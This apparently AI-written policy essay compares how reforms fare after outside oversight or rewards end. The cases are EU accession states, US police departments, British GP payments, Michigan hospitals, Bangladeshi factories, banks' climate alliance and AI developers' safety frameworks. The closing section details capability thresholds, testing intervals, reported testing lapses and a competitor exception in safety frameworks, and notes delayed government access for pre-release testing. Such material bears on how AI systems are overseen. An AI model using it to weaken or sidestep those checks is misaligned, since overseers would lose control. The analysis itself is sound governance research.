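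### Was compliance only formal?

A good record of adopting EU rules might hide decoupling, a gap between the rules and what happens in practice. Falkner and Treib, whose work Chiva summarises, studied social policy in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. They placed all four in a "world of dead letters", where states pass EU rules but do much less to enforce them. Italy and Ireland were already in this group, so the problem was not purely an eastern one. A 2005 Open Society Institute report, described by IPS, found that new equality laws had made no meaningful difference to the daily lives of men and women. However, ten countries had joined only a year earlier, so it was early to judge.

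Infringement figures could easily miss cases where a country passes a law but its officials ignore it. The Commission can check for itself whether a parliament has passed a law, but it relies heavily on complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups to learn that officials aren't following it. If people in new member states complain less, the figures will make their governments look more compliant than they are.

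Researchers have therefore also examined how states apply EU directives in practice. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* cites studies by Zhelyazkova, who did not find that new member states generally applied them worse than old ones. Börzel and Sedelmeier also reject decoupling as the explanation for the newcomers' good record. This answers the claim that eastern countries were unusually prone to complying only on paper, but it does not show that they applied the rules well, since old and new members could be equally lax.

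### How veto players preserve reforms

Gender equality is a useful test of lock-in because the EU demanded new institutions but enforced the demand weakly. Sedelmeier (2012), in *Is europeanisation through conditionality sustainable?*, compared gender-equality bodies in five new member states. A body could survive without further help if the governing parties still agreed with having it. If the government no longer wanted it, its survival depended mainly on whether a veto player could block changes to it.

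Veto players usually obstruct reforms before adoption, but their power to refuse change protects reforms already in place. If a country joined the EU without creating a proper equality body, opponents could use the same power to keep blocking one, and the EU could no longer offer membership in exchange. In 2008, for example, the Czech president, Václav Klaus, vetoed an equal opportunities bill that parliament had passed. Sedelmeier found that undoing an earlier reform appeared easier than making up for one that had never happened. Outsiders with temporary leverage therefore have good reason to insist that a reform be finished before they grant the reward, and that someone who supports it can veto its removal. In an AI company, a board committee could hold that veto if managers needed its consent to weaken a safety policy.

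Many of these reforms lasted. *Defending Women's Rights in Europe*, a 2015 book by Avdeyeva that Chiva discusses, found that Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania kept the equality institutions and policies they had adopted to join. Avdeyeva credits political parties, supportive groups in society and women in the cabinet. Sedelmeier's earlier study, *Post-accession compliance with EU gender equality legislation in post-communist new member states*, found no significant difference between four countries' compliance before and after entry. Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia did well in both periods, while the Czech Republic did considerably worse in both. A country's progress by the time it joined predicted its later compliance better than the loss of EU leverage did.

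### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

The EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania in January 2007 although it still had doubts about their courts and corruption. To keep some influence, the Commission set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, with six benchmarks for Bulgaria and four for Romania, and at first reported on their progress every six months. This was close to a benchmark with no reward attached, because the Commission kept assessing the two governments after they had received the main reward, membership.

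Gateva (2010), in *Post-Accession Conditionality*, interviewed more than 80 people, mostly EU and national officials, and concluded that the monitoring was thorough but the penalties were too weak. For three years the Commission could have suspended other EU countries' duty to recognise Bulgarian and Romanian court decisions, including arrest warrants, but it never did. One official called this a "Mickey Mouse clause", and another pointed out that ending judicial cooperation would have done nothing to improve the courts. Using the penalty would also have put the Commission's own reputation at risk, because it would have suggested that the EU had admitted the two countries too soon. Outsiders who have already granted a reward may be reluctant to say that the recipient did not deserve it.

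Withholding money seemed to work better. In 2008 the Commission suspended more than €500 million of EU funds for Bulgaria over suspected fraud and poor management, and Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of it. The cut was legally separate from the benchmarks, but an official told Gateva that it had strongly motivated the Bulgarian government. The same official thought things would have been much worse without the monitoring. Officials who helped run the system are not neutral judges of it, and Gateva covered only its first three years.

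In *Monitoring, Money and Migrants*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches compared governance indicators across countries and found no systematic evidence that Bulgaria and Romania had reversed their reforms after joining the European Union, although reform had slowed.

### Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors

Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019), in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, took a more favourable view of the monitoring, at least in Romania. They scored 600 assessments of anti-corruption measures in the Commission's reports from 2007 to 2015, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (very good progress or full implementation). Romania's scores rose to a high level by 2015, while Bulgaria's improved only modestly and with more setbacks.

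Their interviews in Romania suggested that the difference came from two institutions. The National Anticorruption Directorate investigates and prosecutes corruption, and the National Integrity Agency checks officials' assets and conflicts of interest. The directorate's prosecutors did not answer to any political body, and they earned enough to have little reason to leave or take bribes. As older staff retired, younger prosecutors replaced them, and the directorate became much more active after Laura Codruţa Kövesi took charge in 2013. The prosecutors were insiders with the legal power to carry out the reform themselves. Their main opponents were members of parliament from all the large parties.

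The clearest evidence that the monitoring protected Romania's reforms comes from 2010. The Constitutional Court had ruled many of the integrity agency's activities unconstitutional, and parliament tried to limit its powers by law. The agency's work stopped for about seven months. In July the Commission sharply criticised these moves, and parliament then voted to restore the agency's powers, although it left the agency weaker than before. The order of events suggests that the criticism helped, but its effect was limited. The monitoring did even less to protect individual reformers. Monica Macovei, the justice minister who had championed the reforms, lost her post in 2007, the year Romania joined, after long pressure from parliament.

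Campaign groups told Sedelmeier and Lacatus that they cited the Commission's reports to pressure politicians, and that there would have been no comparable effort against corruption without the reports. These groups also sent the Commission their own assessments and used its reports when applying for funding. So they had an interest in praising the system, and some of the outside judgements they quoted may have come from their own assessments. The benchmark is still useful to them, because a small Romanian group's complaint is harder to dismiss when it appears in a Commission report.

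From 2010, some member states refused to let Bulgaria and Romania join the passport-free Schengen area until they made progress on the benchmarks, which gave the monitoring leverage. SIEPS's *The EU’s Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* (2012) concluded that monitoring gave politicians stronger reasons to reform, particularly when backed by sanctions or rewards. But Romanian interviewees said the link to Schengen had not helped and had let the government attack the whole system as unfair. The Schengen rules did not include this condition, which may explain the resentment. A penalty that people regard as legitimate might work better.

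Bulgaria is the natural comparison because it faced the same monitoring and the same obstacle to Schengen. Its public supported the monitoring at least as strongly, with 78 per cent wanting it to continue in 2015, compared with 73 per cent in Romania. But Bulgaria had no institutions comparable to Romania's prosecutors and integrity agency. This fits the idea that a benchmark helps most when insiders already have an institution to defend. But with only two countries, many other differences could have produced the same result.

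Some researchers doubt that Romania did much better than Bulgaria. *The Adventures of the CVM*, which used 133 indicators, found that neither country had advanced by more than 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 3 by 2012, and called the difference between them marginal. Romania's best scores came later, but Sedelmeier and Lacatus also found only a weak correlation, about 0.3, between the Commission's assessments and the World Bank's measure of corruption control in the two countries. The monitoring may have helped preserve institutions without yet reducing corruption much.

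The years after 2015 were harder for the prosecutors. In early 2017 a new government issued a decree that decriminalised some abuses of office, then withdrew it within days after hundreds of thousands of people protested. In 2018 the justice minister asked President Klaus Iohannis to dismiss Kövesi, who led the prosecutors. Iohannis refused at first, but the Constitutional Court ruled that he had to agree, and he dismissed her in July. That November the Commission warned that Romania had reversed some of its earlier progress or put it in doubt. The Commission's monitoring had not prevented this, though the directorate survived.

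The Commission formally ended its monitoring of Romania in 2023, but Bakó points out that the old benchmarks reappeared as conditions for money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Romania now had payments at stake under similar benchmarks that had previously carried few penalties. Its record since 2023 therefore cannot show whether its prosecutors could manage without outside pressure.

### Countries still waiting to join

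The EU still offers full membership to the western Balkan countries and Turkey, but their governments have less reason to believe they will get it. Voters in many member states have turned against enlargement, and individual members have blocked candidates over disputes that have little to do with the formal conditions. Macedonia was an early and eager reformer, and the Commission repeatedly recommended opening negotiations, but Greece blocked them from 2009 because it objected to the country's name. From about 2010 Macedonia adopted EU rules more slowly, while its government tightened its control over the state. The country changed its name to North Macedonia in 2019 to settle the dispute, but France and later Bulgaria blocked its progress again.

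Smaller rewards that arrive soon have worked better. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the EU made the start of negotiations depend on the arrest of General Gotovina. Serbia entered talks with Kosovo when the EU made clear in 2011 that refusing would block its path to membership, and the Commission soon recommended Serbia for candidate status. Governments in the region also changed their policies in return for visa-free travel. These concessions were politically difficult, so difficulty alone does not explain why broader reform has stalled. But most were specific acts that outsiders could easily check, and a government can arrest a general without changing how its courts work.

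The Loop's *Why gender equality is stalling in the Western Balkans* reports that, despite EU pressure, parties promote gender equality in their manifestos only when it is politically safe. Manifestos show what parties promise rather than what they enact, but they suggest that EU pressure has done little to persuade parties to take political risks for equality.

The EU's new power to withhold money from members is meant to protect reforms after entry, and it should make them last longer. But it may also make candidates less willing to begin reforms. Their governments know that they could join and still lose some of the funding they had hoped for, so membership is worth less to them. Bakó expects this to deepen disillusionment in countries that have already waited a long time.

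## What happened when outside oversight or rewards were withdrawn, 1997 to 2025

Federal monitors left American police departments on known dates, and Britain's health service stopped paying family doctors for some kinds of care but kept paying for others. Researchers can therefore study the withdrawal itself, although some other pressure remained in almost every case, as it did after countries joined the EU.

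### Police departments after federal monitors left

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has had the power to sue a police department whose officers systematically break the law, for example by using excessive force. Most cities settle, and a typical settlement requires new rules on force, new training, a system for spotting officers who attract many complaints, and progress reports by an independent monitor. Walker (2022), in *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, counts 40 settlements, half of them enforceable by a judge. Oversight ends once a department has met about 95 per cent of the terms for two years.

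In *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, Chanin (2015) used official figures and interviews with monitors, police chiefs and community leaders to study what happened next in Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati. Eleven departments had reached compliance by then, but only these three were willing or able to share their data. A department that has slid back has a reason to refuse, so the three may give too favourable a picture. Many of the figures start after the reforms did, and Chanin had no unreformed cities for comparison, so he draws no causal conclusions.

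Federal oversight of most of Pittsburgh's police ran from April 1997 to September 2002. About a year later, the Vera Institute of Justice found the new training, inspections and early-warning system still running, although officers resented the process and very few of them thought it had improved their work. But residents' allegations of misconduct rose 48 per cent, from an average of 556 a year under oversight to 822 a year in the six years afterwards. Over the following decade, the department disciplined fewer and fewer officers.

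Robert McNeilly, the police chief who had carried out the reforms, stayed until January 2006, when a new mayor replaced him. McNeilly offered to explain what he had done to comply, and the mayor's spokesperson replied that this was a matter of public record. Officers used force an average of 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005 and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012, even though crime was falling. A later mayor replaced five of the seven members of the civilian review board after it began investigating how police had handled protests at the 2009 G-20 summit.

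This timing suggests that a committed chief can keep a reform going for a few years without a monitor, but that the reform is vulnerable when he leaves. However, complaints began rising before the monitor left, so the change of chief cannot be the whole explanation.

Washington's figures are harder to interpret. Complaints rose by about 15 per cent a year during oversight, from 2001 to 2008, perhaps because the settlement made it easier to complain. They then jumped from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009. Recorded uses of force fell sharply in 2008 and 2009, but some of the fall may be due to officers reporting fewer incidents. Walker, drawing on a later review of the department, reports that in 2008 the department weakened its rule that officers must report every use of force. Payouts in lawsuits over force, which don't depend on officers' own reports, continued to decline, apart from those arising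 from two large protests.

The later review came out in 2016, eight years after oversight ended. It found no evidence that excessive force had returned, but it did find that the department's investigations of force had got worse. The reviewers were not quite neutral, because their firm belonged to Michael Bromwich, who had been the department's federal monitor and had praised its success when he left.

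Cincinnati looked like the clear success. Federal oversight lasted from 2002 to 2007, and the city signed a separate agreement with community groups and the police union that covered crime control and relations with residents. According to Walker, the chief and some commanders at first withheld data from the monitoring team and ordered one of its members out of police headquarters, and a judge then made the agreement enforceable in court. Use of force fell by 46 per cent between 2002 and 2012. Allegations of excessive force were 36 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, even though residents could now complain by telephone or email instead of going to a police station.

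Chanin found little or no backsliding six years after the monitor left. Walker calls that conclusion premature, because the city's leaders and police chief had abandoned the community agreement by 2018. He gives no later figures on police use of force, so officers may have kept their new habits after the city dropped its commitment.

Pittsburgh's reform seems to have depended mainly on one police chief and a supportive mayor. In Cincinnati, the union and community groups had agreed to the changes and could object publicly if the department lapsed. This may be why Cincinnati's gains lasted longer. But the power to object is weaker than the veto that protected some equality bodies in eastern Europe, and the community groups could not stop the city from withdrawing.

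Oversight ended more gradually in Los Angeles. Under a 2009 transition agreement, the court kept some authority over unfinished work. The department had also built its own audit unit, which one scholar considered the most important change. Later research found signs of lasting improvement. Either the gradual exit or the audit unit could have helped, but we can't separate their effects with evidence from only one city.

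The Justice Department's experience in Miami and Cleveland is relevant to benchmarks that nobody can enforce. Under President George W. Bush, it sent both cities letters that listed problems with their police and recommended reforms, but no court could enforce the recommendations. Some years later, federal investigators returned, found serious abuse and obtained settlements. Walker thinks this shows that troubled police departments may need coercion, though he allows that the earlier investigators may have missed abuses that were already there.

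### Louisville and Minneapolis in 2025

The Justice Department signed agreements with Louisville and Minneapolis in the last weeks of the Biden administration, more than four years after officers killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd. In May 2025, under President Trump, it asked the courts to dismiss both. No judge had approved either agreement yet, so federal oversight of the two cities never began.

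The mayors of Minneapolis and Louisville both promised to continue the reforms. Minneapolis was already bound to many of them by a separate agreement it signed with Minnesota's human rights department in 2023. A state judge can enforce that agreement, and an independent evaluator checks compliance. Louisville had no second enforcer, but its mayor published a local plan that kept much of the federal agreement and included an independent monitor, whom the city would hire.

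Louisville is therefore the better test of whether a city will reform when nobody can compel it. A mayor's promise on the day of the withdrawal is weak evidence, and a monitor hired by the city has less protection than one appointed by a judge. Even a good first year would not show that the reforms will last, since Pittsburgh also looked good after a year.

### Payments to British family doctors

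In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors' practices for how well they did on a long list of quality measures, such as the share of heart patients whose blood pressure they had checked. The scheme raised the average income of doctors who were partners in a practice by about £23,000, or 30 per cent. The health service occasionally dropped a measure from the list, and researchers could use patients' electronic records to see whether doctors kept doing the work it had covered.

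*Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014), the first large study, covered 644 practices and found that performance barely changed after the health service stopped paying for eight measures, two in 2006 and six in 2011. For example, doctors went on checking the blood pressure of 92 to 94 per cent of patients with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke. But they could still earn money by keeping these patients' blood pressure down, which in practice meant measuring it. The researchers acknowledge that all eight kinds of care remained partly or indirectly paid for. They had only one year of later data for the six measures dropped in 2011.

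A bigger withdrawal in 2014 had a very different result. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Performance fell in the first year on all 12 measures that lost their payments but hardly changed on the 6 that kept them, so a general decline in family medicine is unlikely to have caused the fall.

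The size of the fall varied greatly. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62.3 percentage points, but thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid dropped by only 12.1. Test results enter the patient's record automatically, but doctors have to record advice themselves. Many may have kept advising patients to exercise but stopped recording it. The decline in tests is therefore better evidence that patients received less care. Three years later, all 12 measures were still lower, according to the Jersey Evening Post, and the drop in thyroid tests had narrowed only slightly, to 9.2 per cent.

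Officials chose which payments to end, so the two groups of measures may have differed in other ways. In the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, one of the researchers suggested that health services could solve this problem by choosing at random which practices lose payments.

Temporary rewards may do lasting harm. Kontopantelis and colleagues cite Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, where screening rates for diabetic eye disease and cervical cancer fell by 3.1 and 1.6 per cent a year respectively after it stopped rewarding screening. These losses were larger than the gains made while the rewards lasted. Payment may have displaced doctors' own motivation to screen, as Short and Toffel suspect threats displace managers' motivation. In Britain, recorded advice fell much faster, but the records cannot show whether doctors' motivation had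 changed or only their note-taking.

An AI developer that lost interest in an outside benchmark might likewise stop publishing test reports before it stopped testing. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the developer was still running the tests.

### Infection control in Michigan hospitals

Intensive-care staff in Michigan kept up a safety practice for about a decade. In 2004 more than 100 units were working to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein. Outside researchers helped design the programme, but a team in each unit ran it, using a checklist of five precautions such as washing hands and removing lines patients no longer needed. The original study, *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* (2006), reported that infection rates fell by up to 66 per cent and stayed low throughout its 18 months.

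Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010) found in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* that the improvement had lasted for 18 months after the units' participation in the original project, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study (2011). A ten-year analysis, whose abstract IVTEAM reprinted, covered 121 units in 73 hospitals. Between 2004 and 2013, infections fell from 2.5 to 0.76 for every 1,000 days that patients had a catheter in place.

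The teams trained new staff in the precautions, so the practice did not depend on the people who had started it. They also continued to count infections, submit the figures monthly and report them to hospital leaders. Staff had their own reason to care, because these infections can kill their patients. Hospitals had reason to support them, since caring for one infected patient cost an average of $45,000.

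Michigan is weaker evidence about withdrawal than it first appears, because the monthly measurement never stopped. Outside pressure on hospitals was also growing. In 2008 Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, stopped paying hospitals extra for treating these infections. Across the United States, the number of intensive-care patients who got one fell by 63 per cent between 2001 and 2009, according to *Preventing bloodstream infections* (2011), so Michigan's units might have improved a good deal even without the programme. But the programme probably helped, since *Explaining Matching Michigan* describes a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals that used it improved faster than the general trend.

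The British and Michigan programmes differed in several ways. British doctors lost a payment for specific tasks, some of them little more than record-keeping, while Michigan's staff kept measuring an outcome they cared about. It is therefore impossible to say how much of Michigan's success came from staff ownership and how much from the monthly figures.

Staff commitment also has limits. Schultz, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining the Stewardship*, report that the Covid pandemic derailed national progress against these infections. Hospitals still had strong reasons to prevent them, but a crisis can use up the time and attention a practice needs.

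### Garment factories in Bangladesh

The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in April 2013 killed 1,134 garment workers. That year the Bangladeshi government required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but it did little to enforce the law. J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh* reports that by mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under the government's supervision had formed a committee.

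Foreign clothing companies had more leverage because they could stop buying. European companies signed the Accord, a legally binding agreement with trade unions, and 29 North American companies formed the Alliance. A factory that failed to comply with the Alliance's programmes could lose all 29 customers at once. The Alliance suspended 179 factories this way.

For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) persuaded the Alliance to enforce the committee law at factories in random order. Of 84 factories, 41 received the programme in 2017 and 2018, and the other 43 waited. The Alliance trained committee members, approved a plan of action and closely monitored the committee for six months to see that it carried the plan out. Because the order was random, differences between the groups are much better evidence of cause than anything in the police or hospital studies.

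During the intensive monitoring, compliance with the law improved by a small but clear 0.22 standard deviations relative to the waiting factories. Fifty-six per cent of committees in the programme had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15 per cent of those outside it. Observed safety also improved slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations.

Boudreau returned three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended. The gain in compliance was still 0.22. The gain in safety had halved to 0.08, which was not significantly different from either zero or the earlier gain, so the results do not establish that safety got worse. The waiting factories had improved in the meantime, perhaps because their managers knew their turn was coming. That improvement would shrink the difference between the groups even if the first group kept all its gains.

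The withdrawal was only partial, because the Alliance still audited some factories and could still cut them off from their customers. The period was also only a few months long. The result suggests that a reform can outlast the most intensive inspections as long as a serious penalty remains possible.

The programme also worked much better where managers were already competent, which suggests that outside enforcement strengthened good management but could not replace it. Boudreau split the factories into better- and worse-managed halves by how often managers met workers to discuss production. Compliance at first rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by 0.08 in the other, where workers also became less satisfied with their jobs.

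The trial also revealed decoupling between records and practice. At 13 of 36 factories in the programme, Boudreau's team found that the committee had not yet carried out a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that it had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

The Alliance closed in December 2018, as its members had agreed at the start, and 22 of them joined a successor called Nirapon. Factory owners opposed extending the Accord, the courts set limits on its stay, and in 2020 it handed its inspections to the RMG Sustainability Council, a local body on which manufacturers have seats. By late 2018, only 270 of the Accord's 1,620 factories had completed all the repairs on their lists, according to *Industrial Safety in the RMG Sector in the Post-Accord-Alliance Era* (Moazzem and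 Mostofa, 2021).

Moazzem and Mostofa believe that safety declined afterwards, but their main figures give only weak support for this. They searched six newspapers and found 45 factory accidents in the three years before May 2018 and 46 in the three years after. Electrical fires rose from 1 to 11, but reports of fires with no stated cause fell from 43 to 24, so journalists may have been giving causes more often. Covid closures in 2020 probably kept the later total down. About 93 per cent of the factories with accidents that the researchers could look up had a safety committee. They take this as a sign that the committees weren't doing their job. It might be, but most factories without accidents may also have had committees.

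Campaigners have reported more specific problems. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Excessive employer influence is weakening worker safety protections in Bangladesh's garment industry* reports that factories expelled for failing to make repairs were still exporting, in some cases to companies that had signed the Accord. It also reports delays to a programme for preventing boiler explosions. The group wants stronger outside control, so it is not a neutral source. If the report is right, the continued exports are serious, because a factory that keeps its customers after expulsion has little reason to fear the council.

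### Banks and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Outside pressure on American banks over climate change reversed direction. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set 2030 targets for the most polluting industries. Investors and many governments were pressing banks to act at the time, and membership grew to more than 140.

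Republican politicians in the United States began to attack banks for belonging to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. State attorneys general opened an investigation of six large banks in 2022, and some states refused to do business with banks they accused of boycotting oil companies. The six largest American banks all left the alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before President Trump took office. Canadian, Japanese and British banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their targets with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and in October the alliance closed.

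Banks that left could keep their own targets, and several said they would continue independently. But in February 2025 Wells Fargo abandoned both its 2050 goal for the emissions it financed and its 2030 targets for particular industries. Membership had not prevented backsliding either, since Morgan Stanley loosened its 2030 targets in October 2024 while it was still a member.

In the inequality for reforms after EU entry, the burden of keeping the commitment (K) had risen, while the alliance had almost no sanction for breaking it. Politicians could see and attack membership in the alliance, so banks could lower the burden by leaving and keeping quieter targets of their own. This would explain why membership collapsed faster than the targets did.

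The targets may never have changed what banks did. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) examined lending while the alliance was still growing and found that members had cut credit to their targeted industries no more than other banks had, and had not financed more renewable energy. Their borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets, as they might have been if members had pressed them to become cleaner. A target that never affected lending is easy to keep, so its survival after 2025 is poor evidence that a reform lasted. However, the study covers only the alliance's early years, and lending to heavy industry can take longer than that to change.

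### The cases compared

| Sector | What outsiders withdrew | What persisted | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, Pittsburgh | Federal monitor and court enforcement, 2002 | Main systems for at least a year; complaints rose, and force was higher after 2006 | Reform depended on one chief |
| Police, Washington | Federal monitor, 2008 | Most rules on force, with weaker reporting and investigation | Commanders still supported the rules |
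| Police, Cincinnati | Federal monitor, 2007 | Less use of force until at least 2012; the city dropped the community agreement by 2018 | Residents and the union had joined the agreement but could not block its end |
| Police, Louisville and Minneapolis | Federal agreements that had not yet taken effect, 2025 | Promises in both cities; enforceable duties in Minneapolis | Mayors' support, plus a state court in Minneapolis |
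| British family doctors | Payment for 12 measures, 2014 | Most laboratory testing; much less recorded advice | Tests enter the record automatically, while notes take time |
| Michigan intensive care | The original project's support, but not monthly measurement | Low infection rates until at least 2013 | Trained teams, regular figures and growing national pressure |
| Bangladeshi garment factories | Intensive monitoring in the trial; later the buyers' own inspection bodies | Committee activity for 3–4 months; the later record is unclear | Buyers could still cut off orders during the trial |
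| Banks | Political support for climate targets, which turned into opposition | Some banks' own targets; the alliance closed | Targets were cheap to keep because they had changed lending little |

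## AI developers write safety frameworks while governments seek pledges, 2023 to 2024

It is much harder to establish which practices outsiders demanded of AI developers than of police departments or family doctors. Researchers who studied those groups had a court settlement or a list of payments that named the practices. The companies that wrote the first three frontier safety frameworks also signed the first government pledges, and the frameworks came out within ten months of those pledges.

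### Pledges and frameworks side by side

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. The White House attached no penalties and created no means of checking compliance, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

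| Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | The White House announces the voluntary commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts its Responsible Scaling Policy | The White House adds eight signatories |
| October and November 2023 | Four developers agree to testing before release | President Biden signs an executive order on AI; Britain hosts a summit at Bletchley Park |
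| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies promise to have frameworks | Britain and South Korea announce the promises at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the promised frameworks | France hosts the next summit, in Paris |

By late April 2024, three of the four developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to at Bletchley, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Letting a government test an unreleased model can delay a launch, whereas publishing a framework requires little of a company until a model reaches one of its thresholds.

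### How much of each framework began inside

Anthropic's policy has the best claim to be an internal reform. None of the eight White House commitments included stopping a model's training or holding the model back, so the pause, the most demanding part of the policy, did not come from them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its own unilaterally.

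Even so, Anthropic credited the policy's general design to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and also mentioned emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Many of the precautions it listed for its existing models overlapped with the commitments it had made to the White House two months earlier, but the policy's pause rule went well beyond them.

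OpenAI's framework had more mixed origins. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) presents it as another way of meeting the July commitments, and also acknowledges other organisations' responsible scaling policies. An employee who wanted a framework that autumn could have cited a government pledge or a rival's example, and the document doesn't show which mattered more. The link to the pledge is loose, because the White House had not asked for a framework.

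Google DeepMind had been working on early-warning tests for dangerous capabilities for more than a year before it announced its safety framework, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) appeared four days before the Seoul summit. The announcement, reposted as *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, says the framework follows "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for this kind of policy. The summit probably affected the timing and presentation of Google's work more than the research itself.

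This first version committed Google to very little. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the framework often used the word "aim" and never the word "commit". The framework described several levels of safeguards but did not specify which test results would require them. A company might write such a document either to have something to show at a summit or because it was unsure of its methods.

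### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023 Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with the risk when people had only search engines and textbooks. The second version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), set a more specific threshold for weapons. A model would cross that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

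Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test for level 3 abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for improvements in method. Testers had to get the best performance they could out of the model and make sure it was not scoring badly just because its safety training made it refuse to answer.

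Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, wider than the fourfold gap between tests. For example, the warning might come at 100 units and the danger might begin at 600. A model that narrowly avoids the warning at 99 units would be tested again by 396, so the testers should catch it well before 600.

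This depends on knowing how a model's abilities grow with compute, which Anthropic did not know well enough. In October 2024 it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because nobody could confidently predict that growth. It also reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Few companies volunteer such details, but outsiders had to trust Anthropic that the list was complete.

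If a model triggered the warning, Anthropic needed two sets of safeguards. Before training could continue, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and other attackers without a state's resources were unlikely to steal them. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, world-class experts had to spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously useful help from it, without succeeding. Anthropic also had to use automated filters to detect misuse.

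If the security measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the warning proved false, it could replace the test. If the model was close to level 3, training could not resume until the security was in place. If the model had already passed level 3, the company had to lock down the weights at once, and its chief executive and head of security had to consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

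Anthropic reported that its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that even a long laboratory trial could not settle whether they were dangerous. The 2024 version of its framework required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise, and in May 2025 it activated the level 3 safeguards for the relevant models. Anthropic considers the burden of doing so reasonable, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have paused.

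OpenAI instead graded models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, both before and after adding safeguards. A model that enabled someone with an introductory biology course to create a biological threat would score high. OpenAI could continue developing such a model but could not release it until safeguards brought the score down to medium. Executives made the decision and the board could reverse it, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

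### The exception for competitors

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless scaling of AI made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help in the defence. Anthropic would first have to consult government authorities and make its case publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom".

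Thirteen months later, Anthropic added the footnote about competitors. It wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

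This argument has some merit. If terrorists can already use a rival's model, withholding a similar one protects few people and loses the company customers and influence. But every developer can say the same about the others, so the exception makes each company's promise only as strong as its least careful rival's behaviour. Anthropic had acknowledged this danger in its original footnote.

The change weakened the pause commitment, although the new version was otherwise more detailed. It came while outside pressure was still strong. Biden's executive order was in force, and the deadline for the Seoul frameworks was about four months away. The Seoul promise, which Anthropic had signed in May, had no exception for competitors. Fading pressure therefore cannot explain every retreat, and an outside benchmark that was stricter on this point did not prevent this one.

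### What Anthropic hoped to achieve

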